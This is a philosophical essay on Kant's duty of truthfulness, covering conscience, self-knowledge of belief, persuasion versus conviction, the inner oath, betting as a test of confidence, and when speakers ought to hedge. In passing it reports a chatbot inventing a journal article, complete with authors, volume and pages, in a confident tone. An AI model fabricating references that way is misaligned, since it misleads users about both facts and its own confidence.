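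Kant may have started to change his mind earlier than they suggest. In the 1770s he already counted the answer to Bacin's thief as a potential lie, though it could deceive nobody. By 1791 he could describe a lie told to God without mentioning any intention to deceive God.

More speculatively, Sorensen and Proops suggest that Kant came to believe he had lied to God in his youth, largely because of his religious training, and that he adopted policies to break the habit. The safest policy would have been that of the Quakers, who refused to swear oaths to God, avoided set prayers and hymns, and declined to have clergy intercede for them. Kant did not go that far, because he wanted a full life as a public intellectual. In old age, on their account, he worried that his moral argument for God's existence, the only one he had left, might be another lie to God. The 1775 letter to Lavater at least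 confirms that the general worry was an old one.

The Quaker policy makes sense if Kant is right about the unexamined "I believe". A set prayer or creed gives worshippers the words before they have checked whether they believe them, and they may well say them without ever checking.

Unlike most statements, religious professions therefore isolate truthfulness. God cannot be misled, so a false profession to him is wrong only because the speaker is being untruthful. Kant also thinks that evidence cannot settle whether God exists, so the believer can only examine himself. The two descriptions of formal conscientiousness nearly coincide in such a case, because self-examination is most of the caution he can take. This is less true of historical claims, such as reports of miracles, for which there are sources to examine.

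### Ordinary assertions

Kant worked out this duty for confessions of faith, and it is not obvious that it also applies to everyday statements, such as those about soup. He introduces the closing remark as a reflection on sincerity in matters of faith, and the liar in his example is talking to himself or to God. In Shell's translation, people must become aware of their "faith". Di Giulio takes the object of this awareness to be their belief about the moral quality of an action.

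The wording suggests a broader duty, though. *Dieses Glaubens* ("this belief") refers back to Kant's previous sentence, which is about whether I really believe that I am right, and people can believe that they are right about anything. His argument also begins from whatever someone says "to himself or to another", with no restriction to religion. Knappik and Mayr are mainly interested in moral judgement, but even they read his account of lying at 8:267 as covering assertions in general, since people who assert something express what they hold true. The definition of 1797 covers the expression of thoughts on any subject.

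The duty therefore seems to extend to factual statements. It need not require people to examine their beliefs before every sentence. When Anna tells a colleague that the market closes at six, she is normally aware of believing it without any special effort. The duty makes a practical difference when a speaker has a statement ready but no belief that it is true.

A tour guide might answer "1640" when a visitor asks when the clock tower was built, because visitors expect a date. He has no view on whether the date is right, and he would notice this if he asked himself. He would not be lying under a definition that requires liars to disbelieve what they say. On Kant's 1791 account, however, he has professed an assent he is not aware of having. The chatbot's invented journal article looks more like the guide's date than like a lie told to hide something, assuming that a chatbot can have an assent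 at all.

Factual statements also differ from confessions to God in that the listener can be misled and the speaker can often check the facts. Suppose the guide reflects and finds that he firmly believes the date is 1640, having picked it up from a novel. He is then in Ben's position. On the weaker reading, he has met the formal duty. Whether he should have checked the date falls under material conscientiousness, and depends on whether a false answer might wrong anyone. A wrong date for a clock tower probably wrongs nobody, unless the visitor is writing the town's official history.

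## Whether one can be mistaken about what one holds true

Kant says that people can guarantee their truthfulness, but not the truth of what they say, because they are immediately conscious of what they hold true. If people sometimes misjudge their own beliefs, they can't guarantee truthfulness either, and the contrast on which he bases the duty to be truthful weakens. Kant thinks that people cannot misjudge what they hold true, and he argues for this as a claim about conscience in the closing remark of the 1791 essay.

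### Kant's argument

Moralists spoke of the "erring conscience" of someone who sincerely thinks that a wrong act is right. Kant calls the idea an absurdity (8:268). One reason he gives is that conscience is the final judge, so if it could err, nobody could ever be certain of having acted rightly. This argument is weak, because a country's highest court has the last word and still gets cases wrong, and perhaps nobody can ever be certain of having acted rightly.

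His main argument is better:

1. When I judge that an act is right, I judge an object, and I can be wrong about it.
2. Conscience judges whether I really believe that the act is right or only pretend to.
3. The judgement of conscience therefore says only that I judge the object in a certain way.
4. I cannot be mistaken about whether I judge an object in a certain way.
5. So conscience cannot err.

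The argument is valid, but it depends mainly on premise 4, which Kant hardly defends. Premise 3 makes premise 4 look safer than it is. A flood cannot falsify the farmer's judgement that he believes the bridge is open, but that rules out only one source of error. People are often wrong about other facts about themselves, such as whether they are jealous or have got over a grudge.

Kant repeats the claim in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:401), with something closer to a defence. There conscience judges whether I have submitted an act to my practical reason for a verdict:

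1. Suppose I were mistaken in thinking that I had submitted the act to my practical reason.
2. Then I would have made no practical judgement about it.
3. Where there is no judgement, there is neither truth nor error.
4. So I could not have been in error after all.

This looks like a slip. In step 2, I make no judgement about the act, but I still judge, falsely, that I submitted it. Similarly, a manager might sign a stack of dismissals, sure that she considered whether each was fair, although she never thought about the last one. She has no view on whether the last dismissal was fair, but she has a false belief about herself, namely that she considered the question.

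Kant may mean that awareness of judging is part of judging, so that nobody could make a judgement without being able to tell. That would not help with the manager, whose mistake runs the other way. Two claims are involved here:

- Whenever I hold something true, I can become aware that I hold it.
- Whenever I think that I hold something true, I do hold it.

People can guarantee that they have met the duty of truthfulness only if both claims are true. If the first were false, people could honestly deny beliefs they had, and if the second were false, they could honestly profess beliefs they lacked. Knappik and Mayr find it hard to identify an argument for this self-knowledge in Kant's writings. The most likely candidate is his doctrine in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations, but they point out that it supports at most the first claim.

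They also suggest a moral argument: people ought to be truthful, so they must have access to their own beliefs. Kant does sometimes reason from duty to ability. La Rocca (2016), in *Kant and the Problem of Conscience*, recalls Kant's example of a man who faces death unless he lies against someone else, and who judges that he can refuse because he knows he ought to. But this reasoning would be circular in the 1791 essay, where Kant says that people can and must stand by their truthfulness *because* they are immediately conscious of it. He cannot also infer that consciousness from the duty.

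### A judge of judgements

Kant had earlier taught, in his lectures of the 1770s and 1780s, that conscience can be mistaken about the law or about the facts. The lectures followed the textbooks of Alexander Baumgarten, who treated a verdict of conscience as the conclusion of a syllogism. One premise states a moral law and the other describes an act: keeping lost property is theft, I have kept lost property, so I have committed theft. On this account, a verdict can be wrong because a premise is false or the inference is bad.

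Knappik and Mayr argue that Kant gave up this account around 1790. On their reading, the understanding or practical reason now decides whether the act was theft, and conscience examines only that decision. It checks whether I have really made a judgement and, in the *Religion*, whether I made it diligently. Conscience is now purely *second-order*, meaning that it judges only my judgements. Since it no longer applies laws to acts, it can no longer make the errors that the earlier account allowed.

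Knappik and Mayr contrast this with what they call the standard approach, which they find in Thomas Hill, Allen Wood, Jens Timmermann and Owen Ware. These commentators keep the traditional role of conscience, which is to compare what I do with what I judge I ought to do, and they add the examination of judgements. They then have to explain what conscience is infallible about, and Knappik and Mayr object to each of their explanations.

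Timmermann answers that people cannot be mistaken about whether they acted on what they took to be the command of reason. But to know that, they would have to know what they did and why. Suppose a friend asks me about a bad paper he has written. I judge that I should tell him the truth in order to help him, and I do tell him, but because I enjoy his discomfort. I may well believe, wrongly, that I did what I judged right. Kant himself doubted that people know their own motives.

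On Hill's narrower reading, conscience compares my judgement only with my *conception* of my act, so if memory or self-deception has distorted what I take my judgement to be, the fault lies with them and not with conscience. Knappik and Mayr reply that Kant makes a stronger claim, that no source of error can make the verdict false. Ware restricts infallibility to the second-order task, arguing that nobody can critically assess their duties unconsciously. That shows only that people who assess their duties know they are doing so. It doesn't show that everyone who thinks they are assessing their duties is right, and the manager thought so and was mistaken.

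Good evidence still supports the standard approach. In the 1797 book where he repeats the infallibility claim, Kant also describes conscience as an inner court that tries a person's deeds (6:438). Knappik and Mayr treat this description as left over from his earlier view, in a part of the book that stays close to Baumgarten. Kahn, in *Kant's Theory of Conscience*, takes it at face value. He holds that the most essential function of conscience is to determine whether people have acted in accordance with the moral law, and that checking their diligence is a further function. Kahn also points out that for Kant, conscience can reproach people for as long as they remember a misdeed. It would be odd if the reproach were always about careless judging and never about the deed.

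The second-order reading fits the 1791 passage, where Kant denies that the judgement of conscience is about the object, but it fits his writings on conscience as a whole less well. Only the 1791 claim matters for the duty of truthfulness. The farmer needs to know what he believes about the bridge, whether or not conscience also judges his actions.

### Certainty and belief

Knappik and Mayr defend a version of Kant's claim for moral judgements in his strict sense, which require certainty and diligence. They define a proposition as certain for someone if, as far as she can tell, she is rationally obliged to assent to it. Under this definition, she can be certain of something false, and even be certain because of a mistake in logic.

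They give the example of a soldier who is ordered to imprison civilians who have taken no part in the fighting, and who asks himself whether he is certain that he may obey. If he answers no, he is right, because to think that there are open doubts is already to have a doubt. If he cannot decide, he is not certain either, since he evidently does not find the conclusion compelling. If he answers yes, he might still feel uneasy, and then his belief that he is certain is false. They reply that a rational person cannot remain in this conflict for long, because either the belief or the unease will give way. They therefore claim infallibility only for a *stable* belief that one is certain.

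On this account, diligence follows from certainty, because if the soldier has no doubts left, there is nothing more to examine as far as he can tell. Knappik and Mayr accept that he may still have overlooked considerations that were available to him.

Being unsure whether one is certain does seem to be a way of being uncertain. The claim that anyone who believes they are certain is certain is less convincing, because people can hold that belief for years while still having doubts. A woman may tell everyone, herself included, that she is certain she was right to sell the family farm, yet feel uneasy whenever she drives past it. Kant's duty applies to people who are not fully rational, so the claim can't be defended by replying that a fully rational person would resolve this conflict.

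Knappik and Mayr themselves limit the claim to present judgements. Suppose that someone acts without being certain that the act is permissible, and a year later learns that it clearly was. To find out whether he acted conscientiously, he has to remember what he thought at the time, and memory is fallible. So Kant's claim fails when conscience judges a past act.

A further restriction matters more for truthfulness. The soldier must have a moral judgement before he can be certain in it, and Knappik and Mayr do not argue that he can know infallibly that he has one. They take this assumption from Kant and note that it is widely rejected today. They think that even without it, people cannot err about whether they are certain. That would help the farmer only modestly. If he thinks that the bridge is probably open, he can tell from his doubt that he is not certain, but not whether he believes that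 the bridge is open or merely hopes so.

Eldem (2018), in *Kant's Conception of Conscience and Reflexive Judgment*, rejects this strategy. Kant regards judging as an activity that people can always do badly, so a second-order judgement should be as fallible as any other. Eldem looks for the infallibility in feeling instead. The voice of conscience comes involuntarily and brings a distinctive awe that mixes respect and fear. People cannot be wrong about hearing it, much as someone in a desert can be wrong about whether there is water ahead but not about whether there seems to be.

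This explains why Kant says that conscience speaks involuntarily, but it fits the 1791 passage badly, since there he says that what cannot be mistaken is a judgement, or rather a proposition. It also rules out error only about a feeling, when the question is whether one can be mistaken about what one holds true. The farmer might be unable to be wrong about feeling awe and still not know from that feeling whether he believes the bridge is open.

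### Self-deception

A man who has lent his brother money might talk himself into believing he will get it back, by dwelling on the one time his brother repaid him and avoiding any thought of the other times. Knappik and Mayr allow for this kind of self-deception, in which people silence their doubts until none are left. The man's case is no objection to Kant's premise, because he is right that he now believes his brother will repay him, even though that belief is false.

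It would be different if he told himself that he believed his brother while quietly cutting the sum out of his household budget and changing the subject whenever his wife mentioned it. His conduct suggests that he does not expect the money, and if so, he is mistaken about what he holds true. Kant could answer that the man is aware of his doubt and is lying to himself. Wood describes the inner lie as telling oneself that one believes something while being aware, before one's conscience, of doubting it. Some self-deceivers are probably like that, but others may avoid the subject so successfully that the doubt never comes to mind.

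In the *Religion*, Kant himself corrects a believer about his own certainty. He imagines an inquisitor who would die for his faith and who condemns a heretic to death. Kant says we can tell this man outright that he could not have been entirely certain he was doing no wrong. If the inquisitor insists that he was, Kant's view implies that he is mistaken about his own state of mind. Knappik and Mayr preserve Kant's consistency by reading him as making a psychological claim, that with a life at stake nobody could silence every doubt. This claim seems too optimistic, since some inquisitors may have had no doubts.

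La Rocca thinks the strength of the inquisitor's conviction is irrelevant. The inquisitor relies on historical documents, which cannot give him the certainty he would need to justify killing someone, however firmly he believes them. He may know exactly how sure he feels and still misjudge what kind of belief he has.

### A creed recited from habit

Wood quotes Kant's recollection of the catechism he had to memorise at school. Kant says the pupils could recite every detail and thought they understood it, but the more they reflected on it as they grew up, the less sense it made to them. The children were wrong about whether they understood what they were reciting, which is a fact about their own minds.

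A parishioner who has declared his belief in the resurrection of the body every Sunday for forty years could make a similar mistake. Asked whether he really believes it, he examines himself, finds the words familiar, thinks of no objection, and says yes. He may have mistaken familiarity for belief, or he may have nothing definite in mind to believe. Kant's complaint about people who profess a belief without examining themselves does not apply to him, because he examined himself before answering.

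One could insist that he did not look properly. But if every mistake counts as a failure to look properly, the claim that people who look properly cannot be mistaken is true by definition, and it gives no one a reason to trust what they find when they look.

### Persuasion

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A820/B848), Kant distinguishes persuasion from *conviction* (*Überzeugung*). In persuasion, a person mistakes a merely subjective ground for an objective one. The ground of conviction is objectively sufficient and so valid for anyone who has reason.

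Suppose a juror thinks the accused is guilty because he looks like a man who once cheated her, but believes her judgment rests on the evidence. She is right that she holds him guilty but wrong about what her assent rests on, and therefore about whether it is conviction. Kant adds (A821/B849) that people cannot distinguish persuasion from conviction subjectively. To tell which she has, the juror would have to put her grounds to the other jurors and see whether those grounds have the same effect on their reason as on hers.

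Persuasion is therefore compatible with Kant's premise if the premise is only that people know *whether* they hold something true, but not if it is that they also know what kind of assent they have. The narrower premise is enough for someone who says only "I think he did it", but someone who says "I am convinced" may need the wider one.

Shell points to a religious example in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*. Some people believe in God partly on moral grounds and partly because nature seems so well designed. The apparent design adds rhetorical force, and they come to treat any examination of the proof as an outrageous doubt. They merge the two grounds and find it hard to recognise which one supports their belief. Kant says persuasion and conviction differ in kind, not only in degree, so these believers could not tell which they have by noticing how sure they feel. Yet in 1791 he asks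 everyone to be truthful about their convictions, including people who, on his own account, cannot tell by introspection whether they have any.

### Pretending until one believes

Kant comes close to conceding the problem in a footnote to his account of formal conscientiousness (8:268). He writes that people feign conviction even in their inner professions, when they have no conviction or have one of a different kind or degree than they claim. He adds in parentheses that this dishonesty gradually turns into real persuasion.

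A candidate for the Prussian ministry might swear that he believes in miracles he actually doubts. In the first year he knows that he is pretending. But he preaches on the miracles, defends them to sceptical friends and teaches them to his children, and by the fifteenth year he believes in them. He can now examine himself carefully and truthfully say that he believes, and an infallible conscience would have to agree. Evans and colleagues raised the same concern about machines when they wrote about strategic delusion.

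The candidate's case does not strictly contradict the infallibility claim. That claim concerns what a person holds true at the moment, and the candidate may be right about this in both the first year and the fifteenth. We can still blame him for his early professions, which he knew at the time were insincere. But he may no longer be able to blame himself, because he would have to remember that he began by pretending, and he has a strong incentive to remember that he always believed.

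The years in between are more troublesome for Kant. If the change is gradual, there may be no particular day when the candidate stops pretending and starts to believe. If he asks himself in the seventh year whether he believes in the miracles, there may be no clear answer, or he may miss the answer because he is so used to saying yes. He is then least reliably aware of his own assent, yet a truthful "I am not sure that I believe this" might still stop the process. By the fifteenth year it is too late for that. He cannot tell by introspection that what he has is persuasion, and he will sincerely call it conviction.

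Eldem notices that inner feigning threatens the infallibility claim, and suggests that conscience speaks with a voice of persuasion that "sounds like" conviction, and that people can recognise this voice by the awe that comes with it. This does not seem to help the candidate, because after fifteen years in the pulpit he may well feel awe when he thinks about the miracles.

### What survives if self-knowledge is fallible

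If people can misjudge what they hold true, Kant cannot require them to guarantee their truthfulness, because "ought implies can." The same principle already excuses them from guaranteeing that what they say is true. An honest mistake about one's own belief would then be excusable for the same reason as an honest mistake about a bridge.

The duty is easier to defend than the guarantee. In his second description of formal conscientiousness, Kant requires *care* in becoming aware of one's belief, and care has a point only where one might otherwise get something wrong. On Knappik and Mayr's account of self-knowledge, a little care could be enough, since people form a correct belief about their own judgement as soon as something prompts them to ask. La Rocca thinks much more is needed. He says that because people cannot tell persuasion from conviction by inspection, their relation to their beliefs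 is not immediate and there is no "simple sincerity". On his view, conscience has to work by self-examination, both during and after deliberation. He draws on notes from Kant's lectures of 1793–94, in which the examination includes making sure that one knows of no circumstance that would shake one's certainty.

La Rocca's view fits the hard cases better, and it suggests that a careful person should do more than introspect. The man who lent the money can look at his household budget. The parishioner can try to say in his own words what he expects to happen to his body. The candidate can ask himself what he would say about the miracles if his post did not depend on them. These checks are not conclusive, but each man would learn something that he could not have learned just by asking himself whether he believes. A duty to make such checks does not presuppose infallible self-knowledge, so it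 could in principle also apply to a language model whose reports about itself were only partly reliable.

It also affects what people should say once they have checked what they believe. If the lender has noticed what he did to his budget, he can no longer truthfully tell his wife, "I'm sure he'll pay me back." He could say that he would like to think so but is not counting on it. If he checked as carefully as the occasion required and is still mistaken about what he believes, he has told her something false about himself without lying. But if he says he is sure without having checked, he cannot excuse himself by saying that self-knowledge is difficult.

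## Degrees of conviction, the inner oath and hedging

The man who lent his brother money might think he will probably get it back. If he tells his wife he is sure of it, he overstates a belief he does hold. Kant's duty covers this kind of misreport as well as claiming a belief one does not hold at all.

### How strongly, as well as whether

The evidence is in Kant's sentence about the person who says "I believe" without looking into himself. *Kant on Negative Wisdom* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes an English version, as Chignell does, in which the man has not checked whether he is conscious of believing the claim "or at least of holding it to some degree". On that wording any degree would do, so a man only faintly inclined to believe could profess his faith emphatically. Kant's German is stricter, because *eines solchen Grades*, "of such a degree", means the degree the man professes. Klein's Portuguese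 version is closer to the German, since in it the man fails to check in what degree he believes.

Kant's footnote to the passage counts people as feigning when their conviction is weaker than they pretend. A clergyman who finds the miracle stories fairly plausible but professes unshakeable faith in them is therefore feigning, even though he believes them. Formal conscientiousness includes faithful expression, which means stating the same degree of confidence that one holds.

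Ferguson worries that people who habitually say whatever is accepted and advantageous will have no reason to notice when they stop believing it. They are probably even less likely to notice a change in how strongly they believe it. A man would be startled to find that he no longer believed in God, but he could go from certain to fairly confident over ten years and keep using the same words.

### The inner oath

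In the footnote (8:268–269), Kant suggests a remedy based on the oaths that courts make witnesses swear. He describes these oaths as a means of extorting truthfulness and calls them *tortura spiritualis*, spiritual torture. He thinks courts' need for oaths is sad proof of how little people respect the truth, but he also thinks people can usefully put themselves under oath.

In an *inner oath*, a person tests his own profession of faith by asking whether he would dare to vouch for its truth by everything dear and sacred to him. Klein translates this as betting whatever he holds dearest, but Kant's verb, *verbürgen*, means to stand surety. The difference is small, since someone who stands surety also loses what he pledged if what he vouched for proves false.

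Kant expects the question to frighten people, because they realise that they may be claiming more than they can maintain with certainty about something nobody can know by theoretical insight. He thinks the fright may not prevent bold assertions, but it should at least give pause to those who make them.

Kant protests against compulsory oaths of faith but recommends a private one. Klein reads the footnote as a comment on the Prussian law of 1790 that made theology candidates swear to their faith, and as a warning that people commonly misunderstand both the degree and the kind of assent such an oath requires. Kant's two positions seem compatible, because the oaths push people in opposite directions. The state's oath rewards candidates for overstating their faith, since one who swears firmly may get a post and one who admits to believing about half of the creed will not. Nobody else hears the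 answer to an inner oath, and the only danger it brings to mind is overstating.

Kant contrasts both with the ordinary oath of a witness. The witness swears that *if* there is a future judge of the world, he will answer to that judge for his testimony. The court does not need him to profess that such a judge exists, because a man who would lie despite this oath would have no more scruples about making that profession falsely. A witness who doubts God's existence can take the oath honestly because it is conditional.

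Kant thinks the inner oath matters most for articles of faith that rest on history and that someone wants to impose on others. These must pass what Shell translates as a "trial of truthfulness by fire". Feigned conviction spreads from the person who lays down the creed to everyone who repeats it, and Kant holds that person responsible, as the one who vouched for the others' consciences. He remarks that people are only too happy to be passive about their own consciences.

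A person could answer the oath's inner question as glibly as he recites the creed, and Ferguson concedes that even the posture of checking one's sincerity can be insincere. The oath also has only one stake, so it separates the claims on which a person would stake everything from all the others, without distinguishing those he is almost sure of from those he is barely inclined to accept. Ten years earlier, Kant had described a test with smaller stakes and explained the kinds of assent it was supposed to distinguish.

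### Opinion, Belief and knowledge

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A822/B850), Kant sorts assent by two standards. Grounds are *subjectively sufficient* if they settle the matter for the person who has them, and *objectively sufficient* if they settle it for anyone.

| Kind of assent | Subjectively sufficient? | Objectively sufficient? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion (*Meinen*) | No | No | Thinking, from the look of the sky, that it may rain |
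| Belief (*Glauben*) | Yes | No | Firm trust in a life after death |
| Knowledge (*Wissen*) | Yes | Yes | Having proved a theorem |

People with an opinion are aware that their grounds are both subjectively and objectively insufficient. People with Belief regard their grounds as objectively insufficient, so they do not expect them to satisfy everybody. Kant calls subjective sufficiency "conviction", which is confusing, because two pages earlier he used the word for assent on grounds valid for everyone. In the later sense, a person is convinced if the matter is settled in her own mind.

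Kant says nobody should presume to hold an opinion without knowing at least something that connects it with the truth, since otherwise it is only a play of the imagination. The tour guide who answered "1640" because visitors expect a date did not even have an opinion about the clock tower. Kant also rules out opinions in pure mathematics, where people must either know or refrain from judging.

Belief belongs to practical life. Kant's example is a physician who must treat a patient in danger without knowing what the illness is. He looks at the symptoms, can think of nothing more likely than consumption, and treats the patient for that, though he admits that another physician might judge better. Kant calls this *pragmatic* Belief. *Moral* Belief in God and a future life rests on a person's commitment to morality, and Kant thinks that nothing can shake it while the commitment lasts. *Doctrinal*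 Belief concerns theoretical questions that nobody can settle, such as whether any of the planets we see is inhabited, and Kant finds it less stable.

Opinion, Belief and knowledge do not form a single scale of confidence, although English translators call them "degrees" or "stages". In *Kant's wager?*, Merle (2025) argues that moral Belief, which he would translate as "faith", is as certain as knowledge, and that doctrinal Belief is less certain than either. If he is right, a believer can be as sure of God as a mathematician is of a theorem, but on different grounds.

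### One ducat or ten

For Kant, the usual test of whether someone firmly believes what he asserts, or is merely persuaded of it, is a bet (A824–825/B852–853). He describes a man who states his views so confidently that he seems to have put aside all thought of error. The man will happily stake one ducat, a gold coin, but at ten he notices for the first time that he could be wrong. Kant adds that if we imagine staking the happiness of our whole life, we lose our triumphant tone and discover that our belief is not that firm.

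That last stake is more or less the inner oath. Kant uses the same German idiom of both. The bet makes the man *stutzig*, or brings him up short, and the oath is supposed to do the same to people who make bold assertions.

The man with the ducats was sincere, but he had never found out how sure he was. His case is a problem for Kant's later claim that people are immediately conscious of what they hold true, because it suggests that they can overestimate their own confidence until something makes them seriously consider how sure they are.

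Merle points out that the test can only rule out firm belief. If such belief would lead a man to accept the bet, his refusal shows that he lacks it. But he may accept without it, because he enjoys gambling or is too proud to back down. The physician, too, in effect bets his patient's life on a diagnosis that he may regard only as the best of several poor guesses.

Even a refusal to bet proves less than Merle suggests. A man who is sure of his claim may turn down a ten-ducat bet because he disapproves of gambling or because his family needs the money. The test works better as a question people ask themselves, since they are in a good position to tell whether they would refuse out of doubt or for another reason.

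### Turning a bet into a number

Kant changes the size of the stake but never mentions the odds, and without odds a bet cannot tell us how confident someone is. Suppose that Ruth, a librarian, says that an old atlas is in the basement, and a colleague who doubts it offers her a series of bets for small sums. Let *p* be her held confidence that the atlas is there, on a scale from 0 to 1. If she stakes 9 coins to win 1, she expects to gain 1 coin with probability *p* and to lose 9 with probability 1 − *p*. Her average gain is therefore

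*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 9 = 10*p* − 9 coins.

This is zero when *p* is 0.9. At any lower confidence she would expect to lose money. So if Ruth cares only about her average winnings and accepts odds of up to 9 to 1 but no longer, her held confidence is 0.9. In general, someone who will stake at most *a* to win *b* has a held confidence of *a* / (*a* + *b*). A limit of even money gives 0.5, 3 to 1 gives 0.75, and 99 to 1 gives 0.99.

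The same arithmetic shows why Kant's own story yields no number. If his man bets at even odds with a stake of *s* ducats, his average gain is

*p* × *s* − (1 − *p*) × *s* = (2*p* − 1) × *s*.

The average winnings are positive for any confidence above 0.5, however large the stake, so if the man cared only about them and was willing to bet one ducat, he should have been willing to bet ten. Perhaps losing ten ducats would hurt him more than ten times as much as losing one. Or perhaps the larger stake made him think harder, and his confidence fell. Kant has something like the second explanation in mind, since he says that the man becomes aware of a possible error. But he also says that the degree of a pragmatic Belief varies with the interests at stake. A modern theorist would more likely say that the confidence stays the same and only the willingness to act on it varies.

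Kant has no general theory of graded belief. He does not explain how confidence in one claim should fit with confidence in another, how much new evidence should change it, or how strong an opinion must be to settle a question. The philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out such a theory in 1926, using bets as his model. The figure of 0.9 is therefore a modern addition to Kant. The duty of truthfulness does not need it, because Ruth can report her assent accurately by saying that she is fairly sure. The duty requires only that people can hold claims more or less firmly, and Kant clearly thinks they can.

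### Certain but possibly wrong

If certainty in Kant's sense required ruling out every possible error, people would be certain of very little about the world, and nearly every plain statement of fact would overstate the speaker's confidence.

Most commentators think Kant sets a very demanding standard for knowledge. Chignell cites Eric Watkins and Marcus Willaschek, who say that for Kant an objectively sufficient ground guarantees the truth of a judgement. Lawrence Pasternack agrees, but thinks Kant believed people could reach certainty fairly easily, and allows that Kant may have been a bit naive about empirical knowledge. Christopher Benzenberg argues that the grounds of an opinion can give it any probability short of certainty. Since knowledge needs stronger grounds than opinion, its grounds must exclude error. Leslie Stevenson is more guarded, and says that knowledge requires certainty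 but that we still have to work out what that certainty is.

Chignell thinks Kant also had a less demanding idea of certainty. In notes from Kant's lectures on metaphysics, certainty is the *inalterability* of an assent. An assent is objectively inalterable if we know that no weightier ground for the opposite is possible, and subjectively inalterable if we are convinced that nobody will ever have one. People can be certain in this sense and still be wrong. Christian August Crusius, a philosopher who strongly influenced Kant, had already described a certainty that comes from an unending collection of probabilities.

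On this account, Belief can be certain even while it wavers. Job, as Chignell reads him, is full of doubts, and his only answer to them is his own ignorance. But he knows that he will not give up his integrity, so he keeps the Belief that rests on it. The notes classify Belief as subjectively inalterable and opinion as assent that we know might change.

Chignell admits that the explicit evidence comes mainly from lecture notes, which are weaker evidence than anything Kant published. Still, his reading offers a reply to Benzenberg, because knowledge could differ from a highly probable opinion by being more stable.

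But being sure takes more than stability. A woman tracing her family history might think it 70 per cent likely that her great-grandmother was born in Leith, and also know that a fire destroyed every record that could settle the question. She is then confident that nobody will find better evidence for another birthplace. Her assent is about as stable as assent can be, but she would overstate it if she told her cousins she was sure.

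Being sure seems to require having no real doubt now and expecting none later. If Ruth put the atlas on its shelf a minute ago, she can be sure in this sense that it is there. Someone could conceivably have stolen it since, but that mere possibility gives her no reason to hedge.

### Why an unsure speaker should hedge

Ruth has not been to the basement today, and her held confidence is 0.9. A reader telephones to ask whether the library has the atlas on its shelves. The case for hedging runs as follows:

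1. A speaker who flatly asserts something presents herself as sure of it.
2. Ruth is not sure that the atlas is in the basement.
3. So if she flatly says that it is, she presents herself as holding this more firmly than she does.
4. Formal conscientiousness forbids people to profess a degree of assent that they are not aware of having.
5. So Ruth may not flatly say that the atlas is in the basement.

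She can hedge by saying she is fairly sure it is there, abstain by telling the reader she would have to check, or go downstairs and make sure. The argument does not settle which she should do.

Step 4 comes from the passage on the unexamined "I believe" and its footnote. Kant wrote these about professions of faith, but the duty seems to extend to ordinary statements like Ruth's.

Step 1 has some support in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A821–822/B849–850). Kant says there that to assert something is to declare it "necessarily valid for everyone", and that people may assert only what produces conviction. They may keep a mere persuasion for themselves, but they should not try to make it binding on others. By this definition, Ruth's flat statement would go even further than step 1, because it would also imply that the reader ought to be sure.

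### What a flat statement conveys

People often make flat statements without claiming to be sure. This is a problem for step 1, because Kant's definition of assertion does not describe such statements. A man who looks out of the window and says "it's going to rain" does not mean he has ruled out the alternative, and nobody would accuse him of overstating his confidence if it stayed dry.

The objection is right about ordinary speech, so step 1 needs a qualification. A flat statement presents the speaker as sure *enough for the purpose at hand*. If a colleague wants to know which floor to search first, Ruth can say "it's in the basement", because they both understand that he is going to look. The reader on the telephone is about to travel for two hours, and he will take the same words to mean that he can set out without worrying. At a confidence of 0.9, Ruth thinks there is a one-in-ten chance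 that he would come for nothing. She is equally confident in both conversations, but she claims more certainty when she says those words to the reader.

This makes the duty depend partly on the listener. That is consistent with Kant's view that a liar misreports his own thoughts, whether or not he misleads anybody, because what a sentence declares about a speaker's thoughts depends on how people use it. Ruth cannot privately decide that "it's in the basement" means "it's probably in the basement" and then claim that she reported her thoughts correctly.

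Speakers also convey confidence without using any word for it. A person who half remembers an article tends to say that there was something in one of the nursing journals, maybe ten years ago. The chatbot that gave the student two authors, a volume number and a page range sounded as if it had the reference in front of it. If it had any confidence, its answer would have overstated it, even without a word like "certainly".

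### Different kinds of assent

Kant's footnote also condemns people who misreport the *kind* of conviction they have, and an adverb or a percentage cannot correct that. A believer who says he is 99 per cent confident of a life after death may describe how firm his conviction is well enough. But he sounds as though he had weighed the evidence and found it overwhelming, when his Belief rests on his commitment to morality.

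Kant thought that a believer should not say "it is morally certain that there is a God", but only "I am morally certain" (A829/B857). The certainty rests on the speaker's own moral outlook, and "it is" would suggest grounds that he could share with anyone.

Klein concludes that passing off a Belief as knowledge is itself a lie. That seems right for a preacher who is aware that he does not know and also, on Kant's 1791 account, for one who has never asked himself whether he knows. But it is too harsh on a preacher who has examined himself and sincerely thinks he knows. Chignell would call him persuaded, not insincere.

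Because conviction differs in kind, some hedges leave out something important. Kant's physician could tell the family, "I'm treating this as consumption, because nothing else fits the symptoms better." That is more truthful than "it's consumption" and more informative than "there's a 40 per cent chance that it's consumption", which does not tell them that he has decided what to do. Kant describes the expression of doctrinal Belief as modest about the object and firm about the speaker's own confidence (A827/B855), and the physician's sentence has something of both. The believer Wood describes as having a doubting faith likewise has both faith and doubt to report.

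In everyday matters, speakers can often convey degree and kind together by giving their grounds. Ruth could tell the reader, "I saw it there last week, but I haven't checked today." He learns roughly how sure she is and why, and can decide for himself whether last week is recent enough.

### False modesty

Speakers who hedge everything to be safe hide how sure they are of each claim. Ruth's colleague Owen tells people that he *thinks* the library closes at eight, that the lift *should* be on the left, and that the atlas *may* be in the basement. He would bet a month's pay on the first two and nothing on the third, but a visitor could not tell that from his wording. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes has the same defect, because although it is true, it does not help a user decide which answers to check.

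Owen's hedging is unhelpful, and it also breaches Kant's duty to profess no assent of which one is not aware. Someone who is sure of a thing but says that he only thinks so professes an opinion where he has a conviction. He misstates the degree of his assent just as an overconfident speaker does, although Kant's footnote is about people who claim *too much* conviction. Nearly all Kant's examples are of that sort, presumably because churches and officials rewarded firm professions and punished doubtful ones.

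Kant treats understatement as a fault in his own case too. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he says he would be saying "much too little" if he called his doctrinal Belief in God merely an opinion. He also says that his view about inhabited planets is a strong belief, not just an opinion, and that he would bet everything he has on it if experience could settle the question. Spacecraft have since visited every planet he could have seen and found no inhabitants, so he would have lost the bet, though he had reported his confidence faithfully.

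Owen may still keep things to himself, as Kant's householder could, and does not have to announce the closing time to everyone who walks in. He breaches the duty only if his answer makes him sound doubtful when he is not.

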